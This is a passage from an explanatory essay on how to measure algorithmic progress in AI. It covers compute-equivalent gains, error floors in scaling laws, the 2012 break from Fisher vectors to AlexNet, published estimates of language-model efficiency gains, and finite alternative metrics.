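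If the older method can include a learned stage between the features and the classifier, it can reach AlexNet's accuracy with a finite amount of compute. The dictionary system gives an upper bound of about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a target of 79.1%. If AlexNet needed close to the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP it used, the gain is at most about 8. Raw pixels are also a fixed description of an image, and they lose no information, so a family of methods that allows any amount of learning on fixed features includes AlexNet itself and has a gain of 1.

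The technical terms don't draw a clear line between hand-designed and learned features. *Deep Fisher Kernels* describes the standard Fisher vector classifier as a five-layer feed-forward network and trains its Gaussian mixture on the labels. *Backpropagation Training for Fisher Vectors within Neural Networks* (Wieschollek, Groh and Lensch, 2017) also learns a transformation of the SIFT descriptors, so little besides SIFT itself is designed by hand. It tests this only on PASCAL VOC 2007, so it gives no accuracy to compare with AlexNet's. Conversely, the 2018 paper on scattering calls its fixed wavelets a "designed" convolutional network.

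Brendel and Bethge suggest that the two paradigms may make decisions more similarly than it seems. When they scrambled test images in a way that roughly preserved local features but destroyed overall shapes, VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, still scored 79.4%, down from 90.1%. They conclude that deep networks improved on older methods mostly through "better fine-tuning" of a similar strategy. But their own tests show that networks deeper than VGG-16 combine distant parts of an image more, so the conclusion fits those networks less well. Even so, if the older paradigm means classifying images by counting local features, it reached 87.6%, well past AlexNet.

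Under Gundlach and colleagues' definition of a compute-equivalent gain, which is stricter than any of these groupings, a Fisher vector system with dropout and four trained layers is a different algorithm from the one Xerox ran in 2011. The newer system's 78.4% accuracy shows that the old features held more usable information than linear classifiers had extracted from them, but we still don't know how much compute the original design would need to match AlexNet.

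## When is the older method's compute requirement infinite rather than unknown?

An older method's compute requirement is infinite if the method's error levels off at or above the target as compute increases. The requirement is unknown if the error was still falling in the largest run and nobody can tell where it would level off. The two cases are easy to confuse because a curve that levels off just above the target looks almost the same at first as one that levels off just below it.

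### The error floor

Researchers usually describe the fall in error as a power law plus a constant, the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as the basic scaling law. With training compute C, the error is

e(C) = E + A · C^(−α).

E is the error floor, the error that the method approaches as compute grows without limit while the other inputs stay as stated. A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to measured runs, and α determines how quickly the error approaches the floor. Real errors need not follow this curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local description because the slope can differ between ranges of scale.

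To find the compute needed for a target error t, set e(C) equal to t and solve for C:

A · C^(−α) = t − E

C = (A / (t − E))^(1/α).

If the target is above the floor, this is a finite number. As the target approaches the floor, t − E shrinks towards zero and C grows without limit. At the floor itself, the term A · C^(−α) would have to be zero, which no finite amount of compute achieves. Below the floor it would have to be negative, which is impossible. (The last formula can still return a number there. If α is 0.5, for example, it squares a negative ratio and gives a positive answer, which means nothing.)

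The compute requirement rises steeply near the floor because α is usually small. Halving the distance to the floor multiplies the compute by 2^(1/α). Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.093 for their modern Transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM, so the multiplier is about 1,700 for the Transformer and about 31,000 for the LSTM.

If two methods have the same error floor, the older one can, with enough compute, reach any error that the newer one reaches. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then finite at every target error, though it may grow without limit as the target nears the floor. If the older method's floor is higher, the CEG goes to infinity as the target falls towards that floor. Gundlach and colleagues call the CEG function "undefined" at and below the older method's floor.

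Their own estimates avoid this problem because they give LSTMs and Transformers the same floor. They measure loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text, and they attribute the floor of 1.9 to the unpredictability of the text itself. As a check, they let the floor vary between 1.3 and 2.2, and the fitted values for both designs were close to 1.9. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle images and text, also uses a common floor but calls it a structural assumption. It says separate floors can improve the fit over the measured range "without reliably identifying distinct entropy limits".

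For image classifiers, a common error floor is harder to justify. Ambiguous labels limit every method equally, but if hand-designed features discard useful information, that loss raises only the older method's floor.

### Measured, extrapolated or out of reach

An older method's compute requirement may be a measured value or a finite estimate made by extending a curve. It may also be infinite, meaning that no amount of compute is enough. In some cases this is true only with the available training data, and in others it is true even with unlimited data.

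Hernandez and Brown measured AlexNet's compute requirement at its own accuracy by training the network until it reached that accuracy. They also note that fitted scaling laws can supply an estimate when the older model would be too expensive to train. Gundlach and colleagues made such estimates for LSTMs by training models of up to about 20 million parameters and extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of 2023. They estimated a total gain over the LSTM, including other innovations, of 3,360. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The estimate is finite partly because they assumed that both curves have the same floor.

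Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, provide a modern example of a requirement that is infinite with the training data fixed. They trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and placed no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, extra passes through the text or extra parameters eventually made predictions on new text worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. They then greatly strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. With this change the loss kept falling as models grew, along the curve

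loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this curve, a model with about 0.7 billion parameters reaches a loss of 3.5. The standard recipe never reaches it on the same text, so the CEG at that target is undefined.

The standard recipe's compute requirement would be finite if it had more text. Kim and colleagues estimate that it could match the improved recipe's floor of 3.43 with 2.29 times as much text. Averaging the outputs of many models lowered the estimated floor to 3.17, which the standard recipe could match with 5.17 times as much. Both amounts are within the range they tested. When they extended the curves to unlimited text, all the recipes levelled off between 1.89 and 1.96, close enough that they may share a floor.

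A loss that starts to rise, as the standard recipe's did, is better evidence of a limit than a floor estimated from a fitted curve. But the limit applied only to one way of training, and changing the weight decay was the main step in removing it. A compute requirement can therefore also seem infinite because the training settings are poor.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, give a formula for how the floor depends on the data. The loss lies between E and the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and its position is determined by

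h = a/N^p + b/T^s + c · N^q/D^r.

Here N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training examples seen, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The other letters are positive constants. The three terms represent the effects of a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training set. The loss is close to E when h is close to zero.

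Unlimited training removes the middle term. A larger model then reduces the first term but increases the last, so there is a best size, at which h is proportional to D^(−pr/(p+q)). For any finite D, h is above zero, so the loss stays above E even with infinite compute. As D grows, the lowest reachable loss approaches E. Bryant and Liu saw the same pattern when they trained small networks on 10 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The error levelled off at a lower value when they used more images.

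Similarly, a Fisher vector system that levelled off on the contest's 1.28 million training images might still improve with more images.

### What unlimited data can and cannot fix

Nearest-neighbour classifiers show why a claim that a method fails "at any compute" has to specify the amount of data. Such a classifier stores n labelled examples and gives each new item the most common label among the k stored examples most similar to it. Let L* be the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve from the same description of the items. L* is above zero if items with identical descriptions can have different labels.

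*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) presents a theorem that Charles Stone published in 1977. Suppose each item is described by a fixed number of measurements, and the examples are drawn independently from the population the classifier will face. If k → ∞ and k/n → 0 as n grows, the expected error rate approaches L*, whatever the population is. This property is called universal consistency, and no classifier had been proven to have it before Stone's theorem.

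With two categories, the proof treats the vote as an estimate of η(x), the probability that an item with description x belongs to category 1. The estimate is the share of the k neighbours with that label, and it can be wrong for two reasons. The neighbours are not exactly at x, but even the farthest comes arbitrarily close because k/n goes to zero. Their labels also vary by chance, but this adds a mean squared error of at most 1/k, which vanishes as k grows. The classifier's error rate exceeds L* by at most twice the root-mean-square error of the estimate, so the excess vanishes too. The same argument applies to each category's share of the vote, and therefore to a contest with 1,000 categories and five guesses.

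Letting k grow is essential, because with k fixed, Devroye and colleagues show only that the error approaches a value between the Bayes error L* and 2L*. For a single neighbour, *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) gives a tighter upper limit of 2L*(1 − L*). If the Bayes error is 10%, the error of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example may stay as high as 18%, however many examples it stores.

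On raw pixels, the Bayes error is far below AlexNet's 17%, because the 2017 contest winner had an error of 2.25%. A nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels would therefore pass AlexNet's accuracy with enough labelled photographs. It uses no learned features, so if the older paradigm includes it, AlexNet's accuracy was never out of that paradigm's reach in principle. (Training compute is a poor measure of such a method, which does almost all its work when it classifies new images.)

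However, the theorem doesn't establish how many photographs would be enough. A related classifier, also universally consistent, divides the space of descriptions into equal cubes and takes a vote within each. The guarantee requires the cubes to shrink while the average number of examples per cube grows without limit. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 pixel values. Cutting the range of each value in half gives 2^150,528 cubes, more than 10^45,000. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of this space, so the number needed may be much smaller, but it could still be far larger than the number of photographs that will ever exist.

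With Fisher vectors in place of pixels, a nearest-neighbour classifier would approach the best error possible from Fisher vectors. That error cannot be lower than the best error possible from the photographs, because any classifier that uses Fisher vectors is also a classifier of photographs. It can be higher, because Fisher vectors discard information. For example, shuffling an image's patches does not change its whole-image Fisher vector, so no amount of data or compute would let a classifier that uses these vectors separate two categories that differed only in the arrangement of their patches. Only a limit of this kind would make the older method's compute requirement infinite whatever the inputs.

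The systems of 2011 also used linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. Such a sum may be unable to express the best rule, even with unlimited examples. Longer Fisher vectors might lower the minimum error, so anyone making a claim about "any compute" also has to state whether the vectors may grow.

### Three floors that fit the same results

Suppose an older method has an error rate of 30% with 1 unit of compute and 27% with 10 units, and the target is 17%. Two measurements cannot determine the three numbers E, A and α, so a curve with any floor below 27% can pass through both points. The table compares floors of 0%, 15% and 18%.

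| Compute | Error if the floor is 0% | Error if the floor is 15% | Error if the floor is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 100 | 24.3% | 24.6% | 24.75% |
| 10,000 | 19.7% | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Compute needed for 17% | about 2.5 × 10⁵ | about 10⁹ | no finite amount |

If the floor is 15%, for example, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts the distance to the floor from 15 points to 12, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by the same factor of 0.8. The target is 2 points above the floor, so reaching it takes about nine tenfold increases. With a floor of 16.9%, reaching the target would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ units of compute, and with a floor of 17%, the older method would never reach it.

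A third measurement at 100 units would do little to distinguish the three predictions, which span only 0.45 percentage points. On a test of 50,000 images, an error rate near 24.6% has a standard error of about 0.19 points from the choice of images alone. The earlier measurements are also uncertain, and repeated training runs of the same system differ slightly.

The algebra shows why small errors matter so much. Call the three measured errors e₁, e₂ and e₃. The distance to the floor shrinks by the same factor at each step, so (e₂ − E)² = (e₁ − E)(e₃ − E), and therefore

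E = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂).

If e₃ is 24.6%, the denominator is only 0.6 and the floor is 15%. If e₃ is 24.4%, the floor drops to 7.5% and reaching the target takes about a million units of compute. If e₃ is 24.8%, the floor rises to 18.75% and no amount of compute reaches the target. A change of 0.2 points in e₃, about one standard error, can therefore change the requirement from finite to infinite.

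Real scaling curves have the same weakness, even with many more runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed a set of artificial results and looked for all the curves that fitted it almost equally well. When extrapolated to about 300 times the scale of the data, two curves within 1% of the best fit differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed for the same loss. In four published sets of language-model runs, the curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed in compute requirements by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, but the artificial example shows that a better procedure would not necessarily remove the ambiguity.

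The choice of floor can reverse which method looks more efficient. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two versions of the Transformer, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, post-norm overtook pre-norm in the extrapolation to larger scales, but with a common floor, pre-norm stayed more efficient. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

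### Which measurements would settle it?

Failed runs can't prove that the older method's compute requirement is infinite, because a larger run might still reach the target, and one such run would show that the requirement is finite. Failed runs can make it very likely that the method's accuracy levels off below the target, but a proof requires an argument about the method, such as showing that its features are identical for images with different labels.

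Lourie and colleagues expect runs at a few well-separated scales to reveal more than runs at many nearby ones. In the invented example, curves with floors of 15% and 18% predict errors that differ by 0.15 points at 100 units, 0.65 points at 10,000 and 1.2 points at a million. Repeated runs would show how much of a difference is due to chance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends leaving some scales out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them.

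Each run also needs careful tuning, since badly chosen settings at the larger scales can make the method appear to plateau. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

A better fitting method can make distant predictions more accurate using the same runs. *Skaling* (2026) fits the differences between pairs of results, which cancels out the floor, and then estimates the floor separately. This reduced the error of distant predictions from 2.46% to 0.79% on one collection of language-model runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Distant runs are still needed, because the floor in the invented example still depends on the same small differences.

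Researchers can test whether a floor comes from the data by repeating the whole series with a quarter, half and all of the training images. If the floor falls steadily as images are added, it comes at least partly from limited data. They can test whether the features are the obstacle by training a more flexible classifier on the same features, as Perronnin and Larlus did with Fisher vectors. If that classifier fails too, the cause could still be too little data or poor training.

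The published Fisher vector results cannot show whether the 2011 design's compute requirement is infinite, because the recipe changed across them.

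## How do published estimates of algorithmic progress treat the break?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress are nearly always finite, because they either start after the 2012 break or rest on the assumption that older methods can always match newer ones. The best-known estimate for image classifiers starts with AlexNet. The best-known estimate for language models comes from fitting a single smooth formula to a decade of systems, and in that formula enough compute makes up for any difference in algorithms. A 2022 study of image classifiers is an exception, since its formula includes a ceiling and its results change sharply when the target is close to it.

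### Counting from AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold drop in the compute needed to match AlexNet between 2012 and 2019, which is a halving about every 16 months. For each network, they multiplied the operations needed per training image by the number of images in a full pass and by the number of passes until the network was at least as accurate as their copy of AlexNet. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which that copy reached after 90 passes.

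With AlexNet's accuracy as the target, both terms of the ratio always exist, because AlexNet reaches the target by definition and a later network gets a figure only if it matches that accuracy. But AlexNet's own gain is then 1, so its advantage over Fisher vectors is not counted.

The result also depends on small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44 to 30. They also made the later networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) decline smoothly instead of in sudden steps. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four without meaningfully affecting final accuracy.

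They worried that the pace might depend heavily on the target, so they also tried a harder one, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. The two rates are surprisingly close, but the second comparison starts from ResNet-50, not AlexNet. Because each comparison uses a target its starting model had already reached, neither shows how much compute AlexNet would need to reach 92.9%, or whether it could.

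### Gains that nobody observed

Hernandez and Brown believe the algorithmic gains they left out, those behind new capabilities, are probably larger than the gains they measured. When a system does something for the first time, better algorithms may already have cut the compute required by a huge factor. Nobody sees this saving because nobody ran the older method at the scale it would have needed.

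Their example is DQN, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. They write that simply scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals, could "easily" have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No experiment or fitted curve supports this guess. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that new capabilities in general might represent a gain of 100 times or more.

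They also argue more generally that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. Far enough back, the alternative to a clever algorithm is brute-force search, which tries every possibility. The total gain over brute-force search is astronomically larger than any gain researchers have observed between working systems.

The brute-force argument works better for Go than for photographs. Go has a finite number of positions, so exhaustive search would eventually play it perfectly, and the compute-equivalent gain is finite even if no computer could ever perform the search. Exhaustive search isn't guaranteed to succeed at image classification, because the training images don't logically determine the labels of new ones, and fixed features may discard information that no search can recover. The gain may therefore be undefined rather than astronomically large,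 but Hernandez and Brown discuss only the astronomical case.

When the ratio would be an astronomical number "that might not have much meaning", they recommend looking at the whole graph of performance against training compute, where a plateau would be visible. But for Fisher vectors, the graph would contain only a few points, all at roughly AlexNet's compute or below, so someone would have to train larger systems to find out whether performance plateaus.

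### Effective compute

Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute. They ask how much more efficient it was to train the leading 2018 systems than it would have been to scale up 2012 models to the same capabilities. Scaling up includes more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

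Data grows along with compute in this definition, so the requirement would be infinite if the plateau came from the method itself, but not if it came only from the contest's 1.28 million images.

Hernandez and Brown estimate that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiply the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by 25, the efficiency gain in reaching AlexNet's accuracy over the same period. Most of the largest experiments were not image classifiers, however. They included AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota. Hernandez and Brown measured the factor of 25 at an accuracy that a 2012 network had reached, but they apply it to abilities that no 2012 system had. They call this part of the paper more speculative, and they think 25 is probably too low because it leaves out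 new capabilities. If 2012 methods could not have played Go at AlphaZero's level at any scale, the gain for that ability is undefined under their definition.

They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a very large amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. The definition they chose has the same problem whenever nobody has scaled up the old models.

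Later definitions still assume that some increase in scale would be enough. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes one such definition from researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.

### A formula with a ceiling

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published ImageNet results instead of retraining networks. It predicts top-1 accuracy P as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for compute and one for data:

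P = σ(u) × σ(v), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With t for the number of years since 2012, and with compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's, their estimates are

u = 0.889 + 0.159 t + 0.154 ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019 t + 0.063 ln(images).

The terms with t represent better algorithms. For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the formula predicts 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%.

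More compute moves σ(u) towards 1 but does not change σ(v). With 2012 methods and AlexNet's number of images, accuracy can therefore approach 85.6% but never exceed it. The table shows how this limit affects the compute requirement. The halving times are the published ones, and the last column follows from the coefficients, with the number of images fixed.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Time for the compute requirement to halve | Compute needed with 2012 methods (AlexNet = 1) |
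|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 0.8 |
| 70% | 7.5 months | about 50 |
| 80% | 6.7 months | about 100,000 |
| 84% | 5.4 months | about 450 million |
| 88% | 0.67 months | no finite amount |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the halving times to show that the measured pace of progress can differ tenfold depending on the accuracy target. Nearly all of that difference appears at the highest targets. The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84% accuracy, then by a factor of eight between 84% and 88%.

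The reason is that the ceiling in the formula rises slightly each year, from 85.6% in 2012 to 85.8% in 2013. Algorithms also make better use of compute each year, which by itself would halve the compute requirement every 8.1 months at any target. The rising ceiling hardly matters for a target of 60%, which is far below it, but it saves a great deal of compute for a target just under the ceiling, because 0.2 points is a large part of the remaining distance.

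At 88% the effect is extreme. With AlexNet's number of images, the ceiling doesn't reach 88% until 2023. Until then the requirement is infinite. Just afterwards it is finite but enormous, and it falls extremely fast as the ceiling pulls away. The formula gives a halving time of 0.67 months when the ceiling is at about 88.1%, a tenth of a point above the target. So the figure mostly reflects how close the target is to the ceiling, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sudden burst of invention. (The coefficients reproduce the other published halving times to within 0.1 months if the year is 2017.)

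This is the only one of the older estimates in which a target can be out of reach, but the ceiling is weak evidence about real methods. The equation produces a ceiling whatever the data, because σ(v) is always below 1. The ceiling's position is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the coefficient 1.783 runs from 1.194 to 2.315, which puts the ceiling between 77% and 91%. At the lower end, even 80% would have been out of reach in 2012.

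The ceiling also depends on the amount of data. Under the formula, about 28 times as many images would have raised the 2012 ceiling to 88%, and unlimited images would have raised it to 100%. So "no finite amount" in the table means that no finite amount of compute would be enough with 1.28 million images.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halve the compute requirement about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They suggest that Hernandez and Brown's estimate was longer, at 16 months, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Their own table gives this little support, since the halving time is 7.7 months even at 60% accuracy, a slightly easier target than AlexNet's. Their other explanation seems more likely to matter. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet with modern software, so the old network also benefited from years of software improvements.

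The formula treats 2012 like any other year. Extending it back to 2011, which Erdil and Besiroglu do not do, implies that methods from that year would need only about three times as much compute to match AlexNet's predicted accuracy. That number reflects the average pace of progress among the models in the dataset and contains no information about Fisher vectors. A formula with a steady annual rate gives a finite gain for any pair of years, even if the paradigm changed between them.

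### Language models and the shared floor

The most widely used estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for about 230 models on standard collections of text and fitted a scaling law with an added trend over time. With N parameters and D words or word-pieces of training text, the loss is

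L = E + A/(N e^(at))^α + B/(D e^(bt))^β.

E is the error floor, t is the number of years since a base year, and a and b are the rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. The other letters are constants.

Better algorithms thus have the same effect as a larger model and more text. A base-year model with e^(at) times the parameters and e^(bt) times the text would have the same loss as a model from year t. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the older recipe needs e^((a+b)t) times as much compute. This multiplier is finite and the same at every level of loss.

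The estimated gain is finite because the model assumes all methods share one floor, and the fit doesn't test this assumption. In most versions, Ho and colleagues set the floor, E, to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it. Taken literally, this means a network from 2012 could reach any loss above zero with enough parameters and text. They checked that leaving out the floor made no practical difference to the estimated pace, but that check can't show whether older designs had a higher floor than newer ones.

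In the March 2024 version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The later conference version gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. This total depends heavily on the halving time. Halving every 5 months would give a gain of about 3 million-fold, and halving every 14 months would give about 210-fold.

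Ho and colleagues advise caution about the 22,000-fold gain. They found no direct example in their dataset of even a 10,000-fold gain. They also point out that some innovations help only at large scales, so the multiplier should not be constant.

Their treatment of the Transformer shows how the assumption works when the network design changes. They modelled Transformers' loss as lower than other networks' by a fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6%, and converted this into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The calculation would have produced a finite gain even if older networks had levelled off at a loss that Transformers could beat. Versions of the formula with different scaling exponents fitted almost as well, which suggests that these data are not enough to distinguish between such possibilities.

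### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects instead that the formula treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms in a given year. Some have better algorithms than others, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. As a result, the fit overstates the effect of data and understates that of algorithms, or the reverse.

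The bias can be in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a laboratory use less data, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

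Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimate algorithmic progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while their fit gives about 0.04. If data seem to help so little, the formula attributes the improvement over time to algorithms. In a first-pass analysis, Whitfill concludes that the estimated rate of progress may be about nine times too high.

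This correction divides the growth rate by nine, so it reduces a total gain by much more than a factor of nine. If it held for parameters as well as data, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to its ninth root, or about threefold. That seems too drastic a change to base on a comparison of two exponents, which could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. Still, the example shows that the published intervals account for little of the possible error in the formula itself.

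Whitfill's correction does not solve the problem of unreachable targets. He sets the floor to about zero to simplify the mathematics, so in his model the older method can reach every target.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates are mostly higher than older ones, and policy documents still use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study for its figure of a 2- to 6-fold improvement per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now gives a best guess of 10-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also calls Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study. His new estimate is broader than the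 2024 one because it includes improvements in data and in the training that follows a model's main training run.

One common method picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it. A level enters the data only when some model reaches it, so unreachable targets never come up. But the method doesn't measure what an older recipe would have done with more compute. Ho notes that such data can't even show what would happen if someone trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time.

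With few models at each level, the method can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho treats this as an obvious outlier.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates the reverse of the 2012 problem. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a level that the larger model has already reached. But as Ho points out, it doesn't make higher capabilities reachable at the largest amount of compute used so far. Here the newer method may be the one with a ceiling, and a gain measured below that ceiling can't be extrapolated to targets above it.

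*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids ceilings by changing the scale. It combines 38 tests into one capability score with no upper limit, so that a model can keep improving after it has mastered the easier tests. Its estimate of algorithmic progress then assumes that for a fixed recipe, capability is

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b.

Capability is modeled as k ln(compute) + b, where better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged. Solving for compute gives e^((capability − b)/k), which is finite for every capability score. The central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, based on k = 0.168, the average for three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The uncertainty across the families ranges from 1 to 50 times a year.

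The same equation is a straight line in the logarithm of compute and never levels off, so it implies that GPT-4's recipe could match GPT-5 with enough compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. With k = 0.168, closing that gap takes e^(1.05/0.168), or about 500 times GPT-4's training compute. With the k of the LLaMA 3.1 family, 0.12, it takes about 6,000 times. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived between the two, and the paper describes them as a "paradigm shift". Nobody has shown that GPT-4's recipe would reach GPT-5's level at any scale.

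Gundlach and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They acknowledge that a gain can be undefined, but their own totals assume a shared floor. They also show that when the gain depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference, so the same series of models can show exponential progress against one reference and none against another.

The most recent data report loss directly, without comparing newer methods with older ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models after their main training run and argues for loss as a common measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall in loss is finite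 even if no older method could have matched it. To convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, someone would have to extend the older models' scaling curve to the new loss, and would again have to decide where that curve levels off.

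## Which efficiency measures stay finite, and what does each one mean?

When an older method never reaches a newer one's accuracy, researchers can still compare the two with finite numbers, but those numbers answer different questions from the compute-equivalent gain at that accuracy. An invented pair of methods shows how much the answers can vary. With x units of training compute, the old method's error is

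0.22 + 0.20 · x^(−0.3),

and the new method's error is

0.05 + 0.45 · x^(−0.2).

The error floors are therefore 22% for the old method and 5% for the new one. Suppose the target is an error of 17%, like AlexNet's on the 2010 images. The new method reaches it with about 742 units of compute, and the old method never does.

### Ratios within the overlap range

Both methods can reach any error above 22%. Within this overlap range, the gain is an ordinary ratio.

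| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 21 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 558 | 58 | 9.7 |
| 23% | 21,700 | 98 | 222 |
| 22.1% | 47 million | 126 | 370,000 |
| 22% | no finite amount | 130 | none |
| 17% | no finite amount | 742 | none |

Gains of 0.4 and 370,000 can both be correct, depending on the target. The highest ratios mostly reflect how close the target is to the old method's error floor. Lowering the target error from 23% to 22.1% raises the compute the new method needs by less than a third, but raises the old method's about 2,000-fold.

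One option is to set the target at the best performance that every method under comparison has reached. Gundlach and colleagues used a loss of 5.3 when they removed recent improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, because all the variants reached it. They argue that these particular gains hardly change with scale, in which case the choice of target makes little difference. If the old method plateaus, however, this rule puts the target at the point in the range where the gain is least stable. In the invented example, the gain is about 110 if the largest old run used 10,000 units, and about 8,400 if it used a million.

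For the real break of 2012, a compute ratio taken at an accuracy both methods reach might favour the older method. The Xerox system of 2011 reached 74.3% accuracy with at most 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about as much as AlexNet used in 10 of its 90 training passes. Hand-designed features were more efficient at that accuracy unless a network like AlexNet could reach it with that little compute.

### Accuracy at equal compute

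On a graph of error against compute, the compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal gap between the two methods' curves. It has no finite value at 17% error because the old method's curve never gets that low. The vertical gap, which is the difference in error at the same compute, is always finite. With 742 units of compute, the old method's error is 24.8% and the new one's is 17%, a difference of 7.8 percentage points.

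This difference also depends on how much compute both methods use. With 1 unit of compute, the new method is 8 points worse. The curves cross at about 17 units, where both errors are about 31%. The new method is 4.1 points better at 100 units and 11.1 points better at 10,000, and its lead approaches 17 points as compute grows without limit.

Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly all the remaining mistakes and the second removes less than half. Calculating effective compute also requires multiplying the efficiency gain by the growth in hardware, which a forecaster cannot do with a gain in points.

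*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares language models both at equal compute and at equal capability, using its combined capability score. For the equal-compute comparison, it groups models whose training compute is within a factor of √2 of a reference amount and tracks the best score in each group over time. The best score rises by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, depending on the group, with a median of about 0.4. For the equal-capability comparison, it tracks the compute that models need to reach a narrow band of capability, and finds that this falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year. The two ranges are in different units. The paper considers both methods less reliable than its main estimate because they rest on few models.

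The closest real comparison for 2012 is the 3.8-point gap between AlexNet and the deep Fisher network, though AlexNet may have used up to 14 times as much compute.

### Lower bounds

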